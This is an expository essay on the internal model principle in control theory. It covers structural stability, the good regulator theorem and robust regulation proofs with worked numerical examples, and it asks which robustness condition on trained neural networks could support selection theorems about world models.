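# Which robustness condition on learned systems plays the role of structural stability in control

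## Regulators, internal models and the question about learned systems

Control theory studies how to make physical systems behave as desired. One of its oldest problems is regulation, which means holding a quantity at a chosen value, or making it follow a chosen signal, despite disturbances from the surroundings. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and cruise control regulates the speed of a car. In the 1970s, control theorists proved that a regulator that does this perfectly, and continues to do so when the system it controls changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the signals it has to follow or cancel. Some artificial intelligence researchers would like a similar result for trained systems, so that they could infer something about what a system contains from how well it performs. The control result depends on the requirement that regulation be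 robust to small changes in the controlled system, and it is not obvious what the corresponding requirement for a neural network would be.

Suppose a room and its electric heater are the *plant*, the system under control. The occupant wants 20 °C, the temperature outside is a steady 5 °C, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. The desired temperature is the *reference*, and the outdoor temperature is a *disturbance*. Control theorists treat whatever generates these two signals as one system, the *exosystem*, which acts on the plant but is unaffected by it. The *error* is the difference between the reference and the room temperature. A *controller* sets the heater's power, and using the error to do so is called *feedback*. A *regulator* is a controller meant to bring the error to zero and keep it there.

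The cheapest controller for this room has no thermometer. At 20 degrees, the room is 15 degrees warmer than the air outside and loses 100 watts per degree of difference, so an engineer fixes the heater at 1,500 watts. The error goes to exactly zero. If someone then leaves a window ajar, the loss rises to 110 watts per degree and the room settles at about 18.6 degrees.

Feedback proportional to the error reduces the error but does not remove it. If the heater delivers 1,000 watts per degree of error, the original room settles about 1.4 degrees too cold, because the heater would give no heat if the error were zero. At 10,000 watts per degree, the shortfall is 0.15 degrees. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, lists among the lessons of the classical theory of the 1930s that error feedback by itself reduces the final error only with high gain, which means a violent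 response to small errors. A controller can remove the error altogether by raising the power as long as the room is too cold and lowering it as long as the room is too warm. The power can then settle only where the error is zero, whether the room loses 100 watts per degree or 110. Engineers call this integral control because the power is proportional to the running total, or integral, of past errors.

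### The internal model principle

If the integral controller's input is cut off, its stored total stays constant. The exosystem in this example also produces constant signals, a fixed setting and a steady outdoor temperature. *Regulation without calibration* (2025), a paper on control theory and neuroscience, writes this internal model as the equation θ̇ = 0, whose solutions are all the constant signals. The controller need not start from the right constant, because the error pushes it there. Other signals need other internal models. If the outdoor temperature also rose and fell in a fixed daily rhythm, exact regulation would require an oscillator with the same period. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the oscillator as the second standard case, alongside the integrator.

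Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved the pattern as a theorem for linear regulators with several inputs and outputs. For the loop to stay stable and regulation to stay exact under small perturbations "of specified types" in the system's parameters, the regulator must use feedback of the regulated variable, and the loop must include a model of the dynamics of the reference and disturbance signals, with as many copies as the number of regulated outputs requires. The necessity of these features is the *internal model principle*. A year later they extended the principle to weakly nonlinear systems with step-shaped signals.

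The necessity result requires a model of the exosystem, not the plant. The integral controller is meant to work without any record of how fast the room loses heat or how strong the heater is. Designers do use knowledge of the plant to stabilise the loop, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* notes.

The robustness requirement is just as easy to forget. The heater fixed at 1,500 watts regulates perfectly without feedback or an integrator as long as nothing changes. Wonham therefore splits the principle into two assertions, each subject to technical conditions. The first is that error feedback together with perfect regulation implies an internal model. The second is that perfect regulation that is *structurally stable*, meaning that it survives variations in the parameters, implies both an internal model and error feedback. The second assertion derives feedback from the robustness requirement instead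 of assuming it.

### Two meanings of structural stability

The term "structural stability" is older than the theorem and originally had a different meaning. Pugh and Peixoto (2008), in *Structural stability*, trace the idea to a short 1937 note in which Andronov and Pontryagin described certain dynamical systems as "rough". The English term dates from a 1949 translation directed by Solomon Lefschetz. In this older sense, a system is structurally stable if every system close enough to it has the same pattern of trajectories, meaning that a continuous map with a continuous inverse carries the trajectories of one onto those of the other. A frictionless pendulum is not structurally stable, because it swings forever along closed trajectories, which the slightest friction turns into spirals.

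"Structural stability" also has a looser sense, in which one particular property of a system survives small perturbations. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Rough system* recommends calling this the structural stability of that property. Control theory uses the term in this looser sense, and the property is exact regulation.

The heated room shows the difference between the two senses of structural stability. With the heater fixed at 1,500 watts, the room has a single resting temperature, which it approaches whether it starts warmer or cooler. With the window ajar, it still has a single resting temperature and the same pattern of trajectories, so it is structurally stable in the older sense. But it now rests at 18.6 degrees, so regulation has failed. Conversely, regulation can be structurally stable when the exosystem is not structurally stable in the older sense. An exosystem that generates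 constant signals is one example, because the smallest leak would make every constant decay to zero. Regulation against it can still be structurally stable because the perturbations in the theorem do not change the exosystem's dynamics. In Wonham's version, a perturbation may move the exosystem from one trajectory to a neighbouring one, but both obey the same dynamics.

Pugh and Peixoto give a general definition that covers both usages. Given a set of objects, a notion of nearness among them and a rule for when two of them are equivalent, an object is structurally stable if all its near neighbours are equivalent to it. They warn that the steady rotation of a sphere is structurally stable among flows that preserve area but not among all smooth flows. The term therefore has a definite meaning only once someone specifies which changes count. The set of changes across which a system must perform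 well is its *variation class*. For the thermostat, the class might contain every room whose heat loss and heater strength differ slightly from the original's.

### What the good regulator theorem leaves open

In the AI literature, results that infer an agent's structure from its performance are called *selection theorems*. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, introduced the term for results about what kinds of agent a process such as natural selection or machine-learning training will favour in some broad class of environments. The theorem need not refer to selection, and may just describe what all optimal agents, or all nearly optimal ones, have in common.

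An agent in such theorems has a *policy*, the rule that turns its observations and any goal it has received into actions. Its *regret* is the difference between the best achievable performance and its own. If the best policy would earn 100 points on a task and the agent earns 92, its regret is 8. The theorems usually try to establish that the agent has a *world model*, information sufficient to predict how the environment responds to actions or to outside interventions. For example, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives predictive internal state from low average regret on families of prediction tasks.

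The most famous result of this kind is older than the internal model principle. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a system in some state S and a regulator that takes an action R, which together determine an outcome Z. For a thermostat, S is the weather, R is the heating and Z is the indoor temperature. The regulator is successful if the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter, is as low as possible.

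The proof first shows that an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If its actions in a state led sometimes to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall. Several actions may still lead to the same outcome, and Conant and Ashby call choosing among them at random unnecessary complexity. Without that randomness, the action is a function of the state, R = h(S), which is all they mean by a model.

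But a function can be constant. If a room has a shutter that, once closed, keeps the temperature at 20 degrees in any weather, then the policy of always closing the shutter is optimal and about as simple as a policy can be. It satisfies the theorem, but its actions carry no information about the weather. Harwood (2024) makes the general point in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* and declines to call such a regulator a model. He also repeats an older, joking criticism of the theorem, that a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350 °F counts as good because it has very low entropy.

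Critics have found other gaps in the good regulator theorem. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, observes that the proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, so a device that only copies its input to its output counts as a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity, a limit Conant and Ashby had conceded. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets the theorem aside for neural networks, partly because its premises are unlikely to hold in practice.

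Writers often cite the two results together, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* presents the internal model principle as the linear, formal version of what Conant and Ashby required. This overstates what the older theorem requires. Conant and Ashby ask for success at only one task under one distribution of states. If the distribution drifts slowly, they allow the function h to change with it, which is the retuning that structural stability forbids. They also considered error feedback, which the internal model principle requires, to be inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. In their example, a cow's brain senses a cold wind at the skin and raises the heat before the blood has cooled.

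Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a second input. His regulator receives some data and keeps a summary of it, and only afterwards receives the information that determines which of many "games" it has to play. Suppose that the regulator should store no more than it needs, and that any two different states of knowledge call for different play in at least one game. Then the best summary must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the data. A constant summary no longer works, because in some game the right play depends on what the data showed.

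### The question for trained systems

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which training sets so that the outputs score well. The engineer with the heater can write down the plant's equations and ask what happens if the heat-loss coefficient changes by ten per cent. Nobody can do this for an agent that plays a video game or runs errands on the internet, because its plant is whatever it is dealing with, and that comes with no list of parameters. Some robustness condition is still just as necessary. If neither the surroundings nor the task ever changed, training could produce a memorised series of actions that works perfectly and contains no model of anything, like the heater fixed at 1,500 watts. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) therefore does not treat a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an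 agent has a model.

One cannot simply apply the control theorem to the network either. Wonham described the principle as capturing only a primitive sort of intelligence and left learning and adaptation open. In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood concluded that the principle's abstract version, which uses only sets and functions, could not serve as a selection theorem for agents as it stands. This version does not allow for randomness, it assumes the system is already in a good state, and it does not require the controller to act on anything.

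So another requirement must rule out the solutions that work without a model. There are five candidates, and they differ first in what varies.

Under *distribution shift*, the process that generates the agent's surroundings changes (a *domain shift*), and the agent must keep its regret low across the changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) separates agents that receive an explicit label for their current domain from agents that observe only their own history and must rely on *memory*, which is whatever they retain of that history that influences their actions. With *many goals*, the environment stays the same but the goal changes, and the agent must do well on a large family of goals, some of which take many steps to reach. With *adversarial inputs*, an opponent makes the small changes to the network's input that do the most harm, and the output must stay correct. With *perturbed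 weights*, the network must still perform well after small changes to the numbers that training produced. In *open-ended environments*, new situations and tasks that aren't drawn from a fixed list keep arriving, and the agent must continue to cope with them.

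## How variation in the plant forces a regulator to contain an internal model

A plant simpler than the heated room shows how the robustness requirement works. It only multiplies its input u by a number g, its *gain*, so its output is y = g·u. The reference is 10 and the error is e = 10 − y. The designer measured a gain of 2, but wear may since have raised it to 2.2.

### Three controllers for one plant

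A fixed input of u = 5 gives the desired output of 10 when g = 2, but gives 11 when g = 2.2. Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, class this approach as tracking by dynamic inversion. The designer works backwards from the desired output to the input that would produce it, which requires perfect knowledge of the plant and the trajectory to be tracked.

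Proportional feedback adds a correction to the fixed input, say u = 5 + 4.5·e. Putting this into e = 10 − g·u and solving for the error gives

e = (10 − 5g) / (1 + 4.5g).

At g = 2 the numerator is zero. At g = 2.2 it is −1 and the denominator is 10.9, so the output misses by about 0.09. Ten times as much feedback would cut the miss to about 0.01, but no finite amount removes it, because the feedback gain appears only in the denominator. Strong feedback can also make the loop unstable. The formula assumes that plant and controller respond instantly; if the correction arrived one step late, each step would multiply the deviation by −9.9, and it would keep growing. According to *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an internal model brings the final error to zero with only moderate gain.

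For a constant reference the internal model is an integrator:

u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.25·e(t).

The integrator's error satisfies e(t+1) = (1 − 0.25g)·e(t), so it halves at each step when g = 2 and shrinks to 45 per cent of its size when g = 2.2. If the gain has just risen to 2.2 and the input is still 5, the first four errors are −1, −0.45, −0.20 and −0.09. After three steps the error is as small as the proportional controller can ever make it, and it continues towards zero. With the 0.25 unchanged, the same rule brings the error towards zero for any gain between 0 and 8.

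As with the heater, the integrator can stop changing only when the error is zero, whatever the value of g. Isidori and Marconi generalize this to linear systems. They state that if the loop is stable and the controller has both feedback of the regulated variable and an internal model of the outside signals, then variations in the plant's parameters do not disturb regulation. An internal model is therefore sufficient under these conditions, but it is harder to show that one is necessary.

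### What the controller must do at zero error

Suppose a controller receives only the error and regulates perfectly at every gain g in some range. Once the error reaches zero, the controller receives only zeros, whatever the gain. Yet the input it must supply is u = 10/g, which is 5 at g = 2, about 4.55 at g = 2.2 and 4 at g = 2.5. The controller's own state must therefore differ between these cases, and that state must persist while the error stays at zero.

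The controller updates its state x by the rule x(t+1) = F(x(t), e(t)) and produces the output u = H(x). When the error e is zero, the state follows the controller's undriven dynamics, x(t+1) = F(x(t), 0). Depending on the starting state, these dynamics must be able to hold the output at 5, 4.55, 4, or any other value of 10/g that the range of gains allows. The exosystem for a constant reference follows the rule r(t+1) = r(t), which can also sustain any constant. At zero error, the integrator follows the same rule, u(t+1) = u(t).

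*Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) states this as a definition. A regulator has the "explicit internal model property" if, while the error is identically zero, it can generate all the signals that regulation may require.

The conclusion holds even if the designer never intended to build an integrator. For example, the rule u(t+1) = u(t)·10/y(t) estimates the gain as y/u and computes the input that would be right for that estimate. If g = 2.2 and u = 5, the output is 11, so the next input is 5·10/11, or about 4.55, and the error is zero after one step. Isidori and Marconi would call this adaptive tracking, in which the controller tunes a computed input until the error vanishes. But once y = 10, the rule becomes u(t+1) = u(t), so the controller contains an integrator.

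Bin and colleagues give the general form of the argument. Let w stand for everything the controller cannot influence, including the references, the disturbances and any unknown constants in the plant, and let it evolve by a fixed equation ẇ = s(w). After the initial transients have died away, and if each w leads to a single long-run response, the states of the plant and the controller become functions of w. Perfect regulation then imposes one condition on the plant and another on the controller. For the plant, some input u(w) must exist that holds the error at zero. The controller must be able to generate that input by itself. When the error is the only measurement, the second condition is

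(∂x_c/∂w)·s(w) = f_c(x_c(w), 0),  u(w) = h_c(x_c(w), 0).

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the controller's state x_c must change to keep pace with the exosystem. The right side is the rate at which x_c does change when the controller's input is zero. In the example, w is the pair (10, g), all the states are constant, and u(w) is 10/g.

### Wonham's first assertion

All of this assumed a controller that receives only the error. Wonham assumes the same in the first of his two assertions, that error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model. This holds even if the plant never varies. If the reference can be 10 on one day and 12 on another, a controller with g fixed at 2 has to hold its output at 5 on the first day and 6 on the second, again while receiving only zeros.

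His proof uses only sets and functions, an approach that goes back to Wonham's *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976). Let X be the set of joint states of the exosystem, controller and plant. A function α maps each state to the next one, and a function γ maps each state to the controller's part of it. K is the set of states in which the error is zero.

One premise is *internal stability*, which means that the arrangement, wherever it starts, ends up in a particular set of states, the attractor, after finitely many steps. The attractor contains exactly one state for each state of the exosystem, and moves as the exosystem moves. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, with the controller and plant as "an attentive but passive audience". Another premise is *perfect regulation*, which means that the attractor lies inside K.

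The premise of error feedback takes the form

ker(γ|K) ≤ ker(γ∘α|K).

The kernel of a function, ker, is the relation that holds between two points when the function gives them the same value, and ≤ means that the first relation is at least as fine as the second. So the condition means that if the controller's state is the same in any two states with zero error, it will also be the same in both one step later. *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* shows why a feedback controller would behave this way, as if cut off from its surroundings. The error is the only signal that reaches the controller from outside, and it is zero everywhere in K, so inside K the controller's next state can depend only on its present one.

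The last premise, *detectability*, is that someone who knew α and γ and watched the controller's states for long enough could work out which state of the attractor the system had started from. This excludes distinctions in the exosystem that never affect the controller. The restriction is minor, because one can always merge the states that the controller's behaviour does not distinguish and apply the theorem to the simplified exosystem.

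Wonham omits the proof, but it takes only three steps.

1. Pick a controller state c, find any state x in K whose controller part is c, and define α_C(c) as the controller part of α(x). The feedback condition guarantees that every choice of x gives the same answer. So α_C is a proper function, and it describes how the controller evolves by itself while the error is zero.
2. Every state on the attractor lies in K, and its successor lies on the attractor too. Hence advancing the whole system by one step and then reading off the controller gives the same result as reading off the controller and then applying α_C. The controller's undriven dynamics follow those of the exosystem.
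3. Suppose that two states on the attractor had the same controller part. By the feedback condition their successors would also share a controller part, and so would the successors of those, without end. Detectability then implies that the two states were the same state all along. Each exosystem state therefore has its own controller state, and the copy loses nothing.

For the integrator with g = 2, a state is a pair (r, u), K contains the pairs with r = 2u, and α_C is the rule u → u. The controller states 5 and 6 correspond to the references 10 and 12. The integrator reaches K only in the limit, whereas the system in Wonham's simplest version has finitely many states and reaches K in finitely many steps. *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* extends the result to smooth nonlinear systems in continuous time. It also assumes a fixed plant, and relies instead on an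 error-driven controller, perfect tracking in the limit and a suitable observability condition.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) caution in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that the controller as built is not autonomous, because it responds to an input. It behaves autonomously only when confined to the states it occupies after regulation has succeeded, and only this confined system contains the model. The theorem does not describe how the controller behaves while it is still correcting an error.

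### How perturbation makes error feedback necessary

The second assertion assumes structural stability and derives error feedback from it. Since error feedback is no longer an assumption, the controller may read any signal, including the reference, the output and the state of the plant.

A relay that reads the reference and halves it, u(t+1) = r(t)/2, regulates perfectly when the gain g is 2. It holds no value of its own, because each step overwrites the previous value, but it still meets the kernel condition. When the error is zero and g is fixed at 2, an input of 5 can occur only with a reference of 10, so the present input determines the next one, though only because the reference determines both. At a single gain, the formal condition therefore cannot distinguish a controller that holds a value from one that keeps receiving it. The first assertion, read literally, implies that the relay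 contains an internal model.

The coincidence no longer holds when the plant can vary, because an input of 5 can then give zero error at many different references, depending on g.

| Reference r | Gain g | Present input | Next input from the relay | Next input from the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The output is right in every row, and to keep it right the next input must again be 5. In the second row the relay supplies 5.5, which produces an output of 12.1 instead of 11. Any other rule whose next input at zero error depends on the reference would also fail, because the required input is 5 in every row. Using the output instead would not help, since at zero error the output equals the reference. Only the present input and the zero error are the same in every row. A controller whose state is just u must therefore,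 at zero error, compute its next state from its present state alone. This is the kernel condition, which we assumed earlier and have now derived.

Wonham's general argument has the same shape. He introduces a parameter μ with three parts, μ_E for the exosystem, μ_P for the plant and μ_C for the controller, and requires stability, perfect regulation and detectability at every value of μ. He does not assume feedback, so the controller's update function α_C now has three arguments, the states of the exosystem, the plant and the controller. On the attractor it satisfies

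α_C[R(μ_E)(x_E), S(μ_P)∘i_P(x_E), T(μ_C)∘i_C(x_E)] = T(μ_C)∘i_C∘α_E(x_E).

Here x_E is the exosystem's nominal state and α_E is its update rule. The maps i_P and i_C give the plant and controller states that correspond to x_E on the attractor, and R, S and T are the shifts that the perturbation causes in the three components. The left side is the next state the controller computes from the three perturbed states, and the right side is the state it has to reach. The parameters μ_E and μ_P appear only on the left.

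The proof then needs an assumption that Wonham calls crucial, *rich parameter perturbation*. Under this assumption, for each fixed x_E, the perturbed exosystem state takes every value in X_E, the set of exosystem states, as μ_E varies over its possible values. The perturbed plant state likewise takes every value in the set of plant states as μ_P varies. So the first two arguments of α_C can take any values without changing the result, which means that α_C depends only on the controller's own state. The controller is therefore autonomous whenever regulation is perfect, and the rest of the proof follows that of the first assertion.

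This assumption is stronger than the example needs. Wonham lets the exosystem and the plant shift independently while the controller's state stays where it is, whereas in the table the reference and the gain have to change together so that r/g remains 5. In both arguments, variation forces an internal model indirectly, by making every channel except the error useless for regulation. A controller left with only the error must carry an internal model, for the reason given by the first assertion.

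The error has to come from a genuine measurement. Suppose the controller measures the plant's power consumption, which is always 3u, and infers the output from it. At g = 2, it correctly infers an output of 10 from a consumption of 15. At g = 2.2, it still infers 10 from the same consumption, but the output is 11. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) states that, for linear systems, robust regulation is possible only if the error is "readable", meaning that a fixed matrix turns the measured outputs into the error. This is why Francis and Wonham speak of feedback of the regulated variable and not of feedback in general.

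Sontag (2002), in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, gives the plainest reason why some such condition is needed. A system whose output is zero whatever signal comes in regulates perfectly and contains nothing that could generate the signal. Francis and Wonham exclude it by demanding that regulation survive arbitrary perturbations of the plant, though, as Sontag stresses, not of the controller. (An integrator that leaked one per cent of its total at each step would no longer be exact.)

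Sontag was interested in biology, where structural stability seems hard to check in a laboratory. The bacterium *E. coli* adapts its swimming to the background level of a chemical attractant, and structural stability would require this adaptation to stay perfect even if arbitrary direct connections ran from the attractant to the motors. Sontag therefore replaces robustness with a requirement that sudden changes in the signal show up in the output. Under some technical conditions, and for signals that keep returning close to where they began, this too implies that the system contains a subsystem that takes only the output as its input and can generate every signal in the class.

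The integrator loop meets Sontag's requirement. If the reference is allowed to move, the error obeys

e(t+1) = (1 − 0.25g)·e(t) + r(t+1) − r(t).

A jump in the reference appears in the error at once, but a constant reference contributes nothing, so something in the loop, namely the integrator, must be cancelling the constant. Sontag's theorem shows that perturbing the plant is only one way to exclude the empty solutions, which matters for anyone looking for a counterpart to structural stability elsewhere.

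### One copy for each regulated output

When the plant has several outputs, variation in the plant both forces the use of error feedback and determines how many copies of the exosystem the controller needs.

Two plants side by side, y₁ = g₁·u₁ and y₂ = g₂·u₂, have references 10 and 20. Both references are multiples of one constant, so the exosystem's state is a single number. When both gains are 2, a single integrator with stored value z is enough, because setting u₁ = z and u₂ = 2z brings both errors to zero at z = 5. If g₁ then rises to 2.2 while g₂ stays at 2, the first plant needs an input of about 4.55 and the second still needs 10, so no value of z works for both. At z = 5 the first output is 11, and at z = 4.55 the second is about 18.2. Two integrators, one for each error, can bring both errors to zero.

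Paunonen (2015), in *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems*, states the general rule, which control theorists call the *p-copy internal model*, where p is the number of regulated outputs. For every frequency at which the exosystem oscillates (a constant counts as frequency zero), the controller must contain at least p independent generators of that frequency. Some signals require longer generators. A steadily climbing reference, for example, needs two integrators in series for each output, because the exosystem's state includes both a value and a slope. By Paunonen's theorem, if the closed loop is exponentially stable, a controller achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains the p copies. His setting includes infinite-dimensional plants, and he illustrates it with heat flow across a two-dimensional surface. Fewer copies may suffice if the designer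 needs robustness only against a restricted class of perturbations.

*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (Laakkonen, 2017) proves, by varying the plant, that a robust regulator for a system with multiple inputs and multiple outputs (MIMO) must contain an internal model. Laakkonen calls a controller robustly regulating if it stabilises the given plant and regulates every plant that it stabilises. A known formula lists all of those plants as P(X), where X can be almost any stable matrix and X = 0 gives the original plant. The error for P(X) is the error for the original plant plus a term that contains X. Both errors must die away, so the extra term must die away for every X. A suitable X can route a signal from any channel into any other. The loop can suppress the term under every routing only if it blocks each persistent signal in every channel separately, and Laakkonen shows that every element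 of the controller must therefore contain the persistent part of each reference. His argument uses only references, so the internal model is necessary even without disturbances.

Variation in the plant also affects where the model must be. Some plants are themselves integrators, such as a tank accumulating water, where y(t+1) = y(t) + g·u(t). Plain proportional feedback then brings the output to exactly 10 without an integrator in the controller. If the tank instead leaks a tenth of its contents at every step, the level settles at about 8.3 with g = 0.5 and u = e. A controller that must bring both the sealed and the leaking tank to 10 cannot rely on the plant's integrator and has to contain its own.

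### What varies and what the model copies

In all these results the plant varies but the exosystem's dynamics do not. Paunonen perturbs the four operators that describe the plant and the two that determine how the outside signals enter the plant and the reference, but he keeps the matrix S, which generates the signals, fixed. Wonham's perturbations can change a constant reference of 10 to 11, but they can never turn it into an oscillation. Isidori and Marconi present this arrangement as a deliberate compromise between two extremes. Regulation would be easy if the controller could observe the outside signals in real time, but that assumption is unrealistic. If nothing at all were known about the signals, the controller could at best keep the error within a bound. The compromise is to assume that the signals are unknown solutions of a known equation, which makes exact regulation a reasonable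 aim.

The controller ends up containing this known equation. Suppose the equation changes so that the reference alternates between 10 and −10, which makes the exosystem's rule r(t+1) = −r(t). The integrator still removes the error when the gain changes, but it can't do so when the exosystem changes in this way. At g = 2 it settles into an alternation that is out of step with the reference, and the error swings between 13.3 and −13.3, which is larger than the error of 10 that would remain with the controller switched off. The rule u(t+1) = −u(t) − 0.25·e(t) removes the error at both g = 2 and g = 2.2. When the error is zero, this rule reduces to u(t+1) = −u(t), a copy of the new exosystem's rule. Bin and colleagues note that classical regulators cannot handle an uncertain exosystem, and that control theorists have been developing adaptive methods to do so since the mid-1990s.

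Information about the plant enters the controller through its state. After the gain has risen to 2.2, the integrator settles at about 4.55, and anyone who knows that the reference is 10 can calculate the gain from that value. The controller did not contain this value beforehand; the error drove the integrator to it. The rule that makes the state persist was there from the start and is the same at every gain. The controller's rule therefore matches what is held fixed across the variation class, while its state adjusts to what varies. A robustness condition for trained systems would have to specify both what varies and what is held fixed, since a list of the variations alone would not determine what a successful system should contain.

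When the plant is nonlinear, what the internal model must contain depends on the plant as well as the exosystem. The controller must generate the input that holds the error at zero, and this input has the same frequencies as the outside signals only if the plant is linear. If a sinusoidal disturbance enters the plant as its square, the input that cancels it consists of a constant and an oscillation at twice the original frequency. A controller that contained only a copy of the exosystem could not produce that input. Bin and colleagues credit Huang and Lin with the insight that a good internal model must reproduce the required input and not just the outside signal. Their first general solution covered plants in which the required input is a polynomial in the outside signals. The model in such a controller still derives from the exosystem, but the plant's equations determine which of the exosystem's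 harmonics it must include.

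## How much variation is needed, and how much is too much

The two side-by-side plants needed two integrators because one gain could change without the other. Suppose instead that both plants share a power supply, so a change in voltage multiplies both gains by the same factor. When both gains are 2, the inputs must be 5 and 10, and when both are 2.2, the inputs must be about 4.55 and 9.09. The second input is still twice the first, so a single integrator with u₁ = z and u₂ = 2z brings both errors to zero even after a large change in voltage, as long as the loop stays stable. With the same integrator, a change of one part in a thousand in g₁ alone would leave a permanent error.

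### Counting the inputs that regulation requires

Laakkonen and Paunonen (2016), in *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain*, give a general rule for linear plants. Let O be the set of plants the regulator must handle, and let a_k be the part of the reference that oscillates at frequency ω_k, with one entry per output. For each plant in O, a matrix P̃(iω_k) describes how inputs at that frequency become outputs. If the matrix is invertible, the input that regulation requires at that frequency is P̃(iω_k)⁻¹a_k. The controller then needs at least

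σ_k = dim span { P̃(iω_k)⁻¹a_k : P̃ in O }

copies of the frequency. In words, it needs as many copies as there are independent directions among the required inputs. Laakkonen and Paunonen also construct a controller that attains this minimum.

With the shared power supply, every required input is a multiple of (5, 10), so one copy is enough. If g₁ can change separately, the required inputs (5, 10) and (4.55, 10) are not multiples of each other, so that case needed two copies.

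The class may also be finite. An engineer concerned with one particular component failure has only two plants to handle, the intact one and the damaged one. For a given reference, each plant requires one input, and two inputs span at most two directions, so two copies of each frequency in the internal model are enough even if the plant has fifty outputs. But if regulation must also tolerate small errors in the description of each plant, the controller again needs all fifty copies. Laakkonen and Paunonen make this point about earlier work by Locatelli and Schiavoni, who had asked for regulation in a small neighbourhood of each plant on a finite list. The size of the internal model therefore depends more on the number of independent directions in which the plant can vary than on how far it varies.

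The worked example is a laboratory process with five water tanks. Three pumps feed three lower tanks, whose levels are the outputs. A valve at each pump sends part of the flow straight into that pump's lower tank and the rest into one of two upper tanks, which drain into lower tanks 1 and 2. The level in tank 1 must follow a sine wave, while the levels in tanks 2 and 3 must stay one unit above their starting levels. The experimenter sets the valves beforehand, and the controller receives no information about their positions, so the variation class consists of the valve positions.

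Only pump 3 can affect tank 3. Since the level in tank 3 must be steady, pump 3 must run steadily whatever the valve settings, and only pumps 1 and 2 need an oscillating input. Two copies of the oscillator are therefore enough, although the constant part of the signal still needs three integrators. The controller has seven state variables instead of the nine a full internal model would need.

Laakkonen and Paunonen designed the controller for valves that are all half open. The error also died away with the valves at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, but the loop became unstable at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45. In the plant's equations, most of the water from pumps 1 and 2 at those last settings takes the indirect route into the other pump's tank, so an attempt to correct the difference between the two levels pushes that difference the wrong way.

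If the first two valves are exactly one third open, pumps 1 and 2 running at steady rates raise the levels in tanks 1 and 2 by equal amounts. The required difference between the two average levels can then be achieved only if the third valve is half open and pump 3 supplies the difference. No controller can regulate this process across all valve positions, and the guarantee covers only positions where the loop remains stable.

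Cavin and McGrath (1981), in *On internal models for specified plant parameter variations*, had already asked when a suitable controller exists for a specified set of parameter changes. They showed that one exists if the changes do not alter the modes of the outside signals and the nominal plant has no *transmission zero* at any of those modes. A transmission zero is a frequency at which some combination of inputs has no effect on the outputs. The tank process has one at frequency zero when the first two valves are one third open. Laakkonen and Paunonen note that a reduced internal model can sometimes work despite a transmission zero that would make a full internal model fail, because it need not send signals in the blocked direction.

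### Robust to what, and in what respect

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, define robustness relative to which plants and starting conditions count as near the nominal ones, and which property of the loop's long-run behaviour has to survive. A regulator is robust if the loop stays bounded and keeps that property throughout some neighbourhood of the nominal case.

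Whether a regulator is robust depends on which plants count as near the nominal plant. If only the nominal plant itself counts, every regulator that works for it is robust, including the fixed input of 5. If all plants count, a regulator is robust only when it works for every one of them. Useful definitions of nearness fall between these extremes. Two plants may count as near when their parameters are close, when the functions in their equations have similar values, or when those functions have both similar values and similar slopes.

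The property that must hold matters as much as the amount of variation. The proportional controller u = 5 + 4.5·e leaves an error of at most about 0.09 for any gain between 2 and 2.2. If the error must be below 0.1 rather than exactly zero, this controller is robust over that whole range without an integrator. A small tolerance can therefore allow solutions that a requirement of exact regulation would exclude.

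### A class too wide for exact regulation

The linear regulator keeps the error at zero because a perturbed linear loop, if still stable, continues to oscillate at the exosystem's frequencies, which the internal model already contains. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi show that this reasoning fails when the perturbations can be nonlinear.

Their counterexample has an exosystem with state (w₁, w₂) = (sin t, cos t) and a plant with a single variable x, which is also the error:

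ẋ = sin t + u.

Keeping x at zero requires u = −sin t, which one oscillator in the controller can generate. Now let a small continuous function q of the exosystem's state enter the plant:

ẋ = sin t + q(sin t, cos t) + u, with |q| < ε.

If q is 0.02·w₁w₂, for example, it adds 0.01·sin 2t to the disturbance, and the controller needs a second oscillator at twice the frequency. Products of higher degree add further multiples of the frequency, called *harmonics*. For any N, a suitable q can produce any sufficiently small mixture of the first N harmonics and a constant. Specifying such a mixture takes 2N + 1 numbers, one for the constant and two for each harmonic.

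The proof that no smooth controller with finitely many state variables can handle every small q is a matter of counting.

1. While the error is zero, the controller and the exosystem run by themselves. If they have m state variables between them, their m starting values determine everything the controller will do, and therefore the 2N + 1 numbers that describe its output.
2. If exact regulation survives every small q, some choice of starting values must yield each small combination of those 2N + 1 numbers.
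3. The equations are smooth, so the numbers depend smoothly on the starting values. A smooth map from m dimensions cannot fill a region with more than m dimensions, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square. So m must be at least 2N + 1.
4. N can be as large as one likes, so no finite m is enough.

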